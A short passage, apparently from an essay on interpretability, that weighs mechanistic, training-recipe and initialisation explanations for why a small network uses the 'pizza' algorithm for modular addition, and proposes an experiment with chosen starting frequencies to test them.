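Most of these answers are compatible because they address different contrasts. The mechanists' answer explains why 26 is harder than 20, the training recipe helps explain why this network uses the pizza method, and the starting weights explain why the hardest difference isn't 13. The disagreement is over how much the mechanists' kind of answer can explain in a large network, where Lillicrap and Kording expect the list of mechanisms to be too long for anyone to understand.

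In a small network, researchers could test several of the answers together. They could choose starting weights that give three new frequencies a clear lead in size and alignment and, before training, use the pizza formula to predict which differences will have the lowest scores. If the chosen frequencies lost, the account of how frequencies compete would not extend to this design. If they won but other differences had the lowest scores, the pizza formula would be missing something important.
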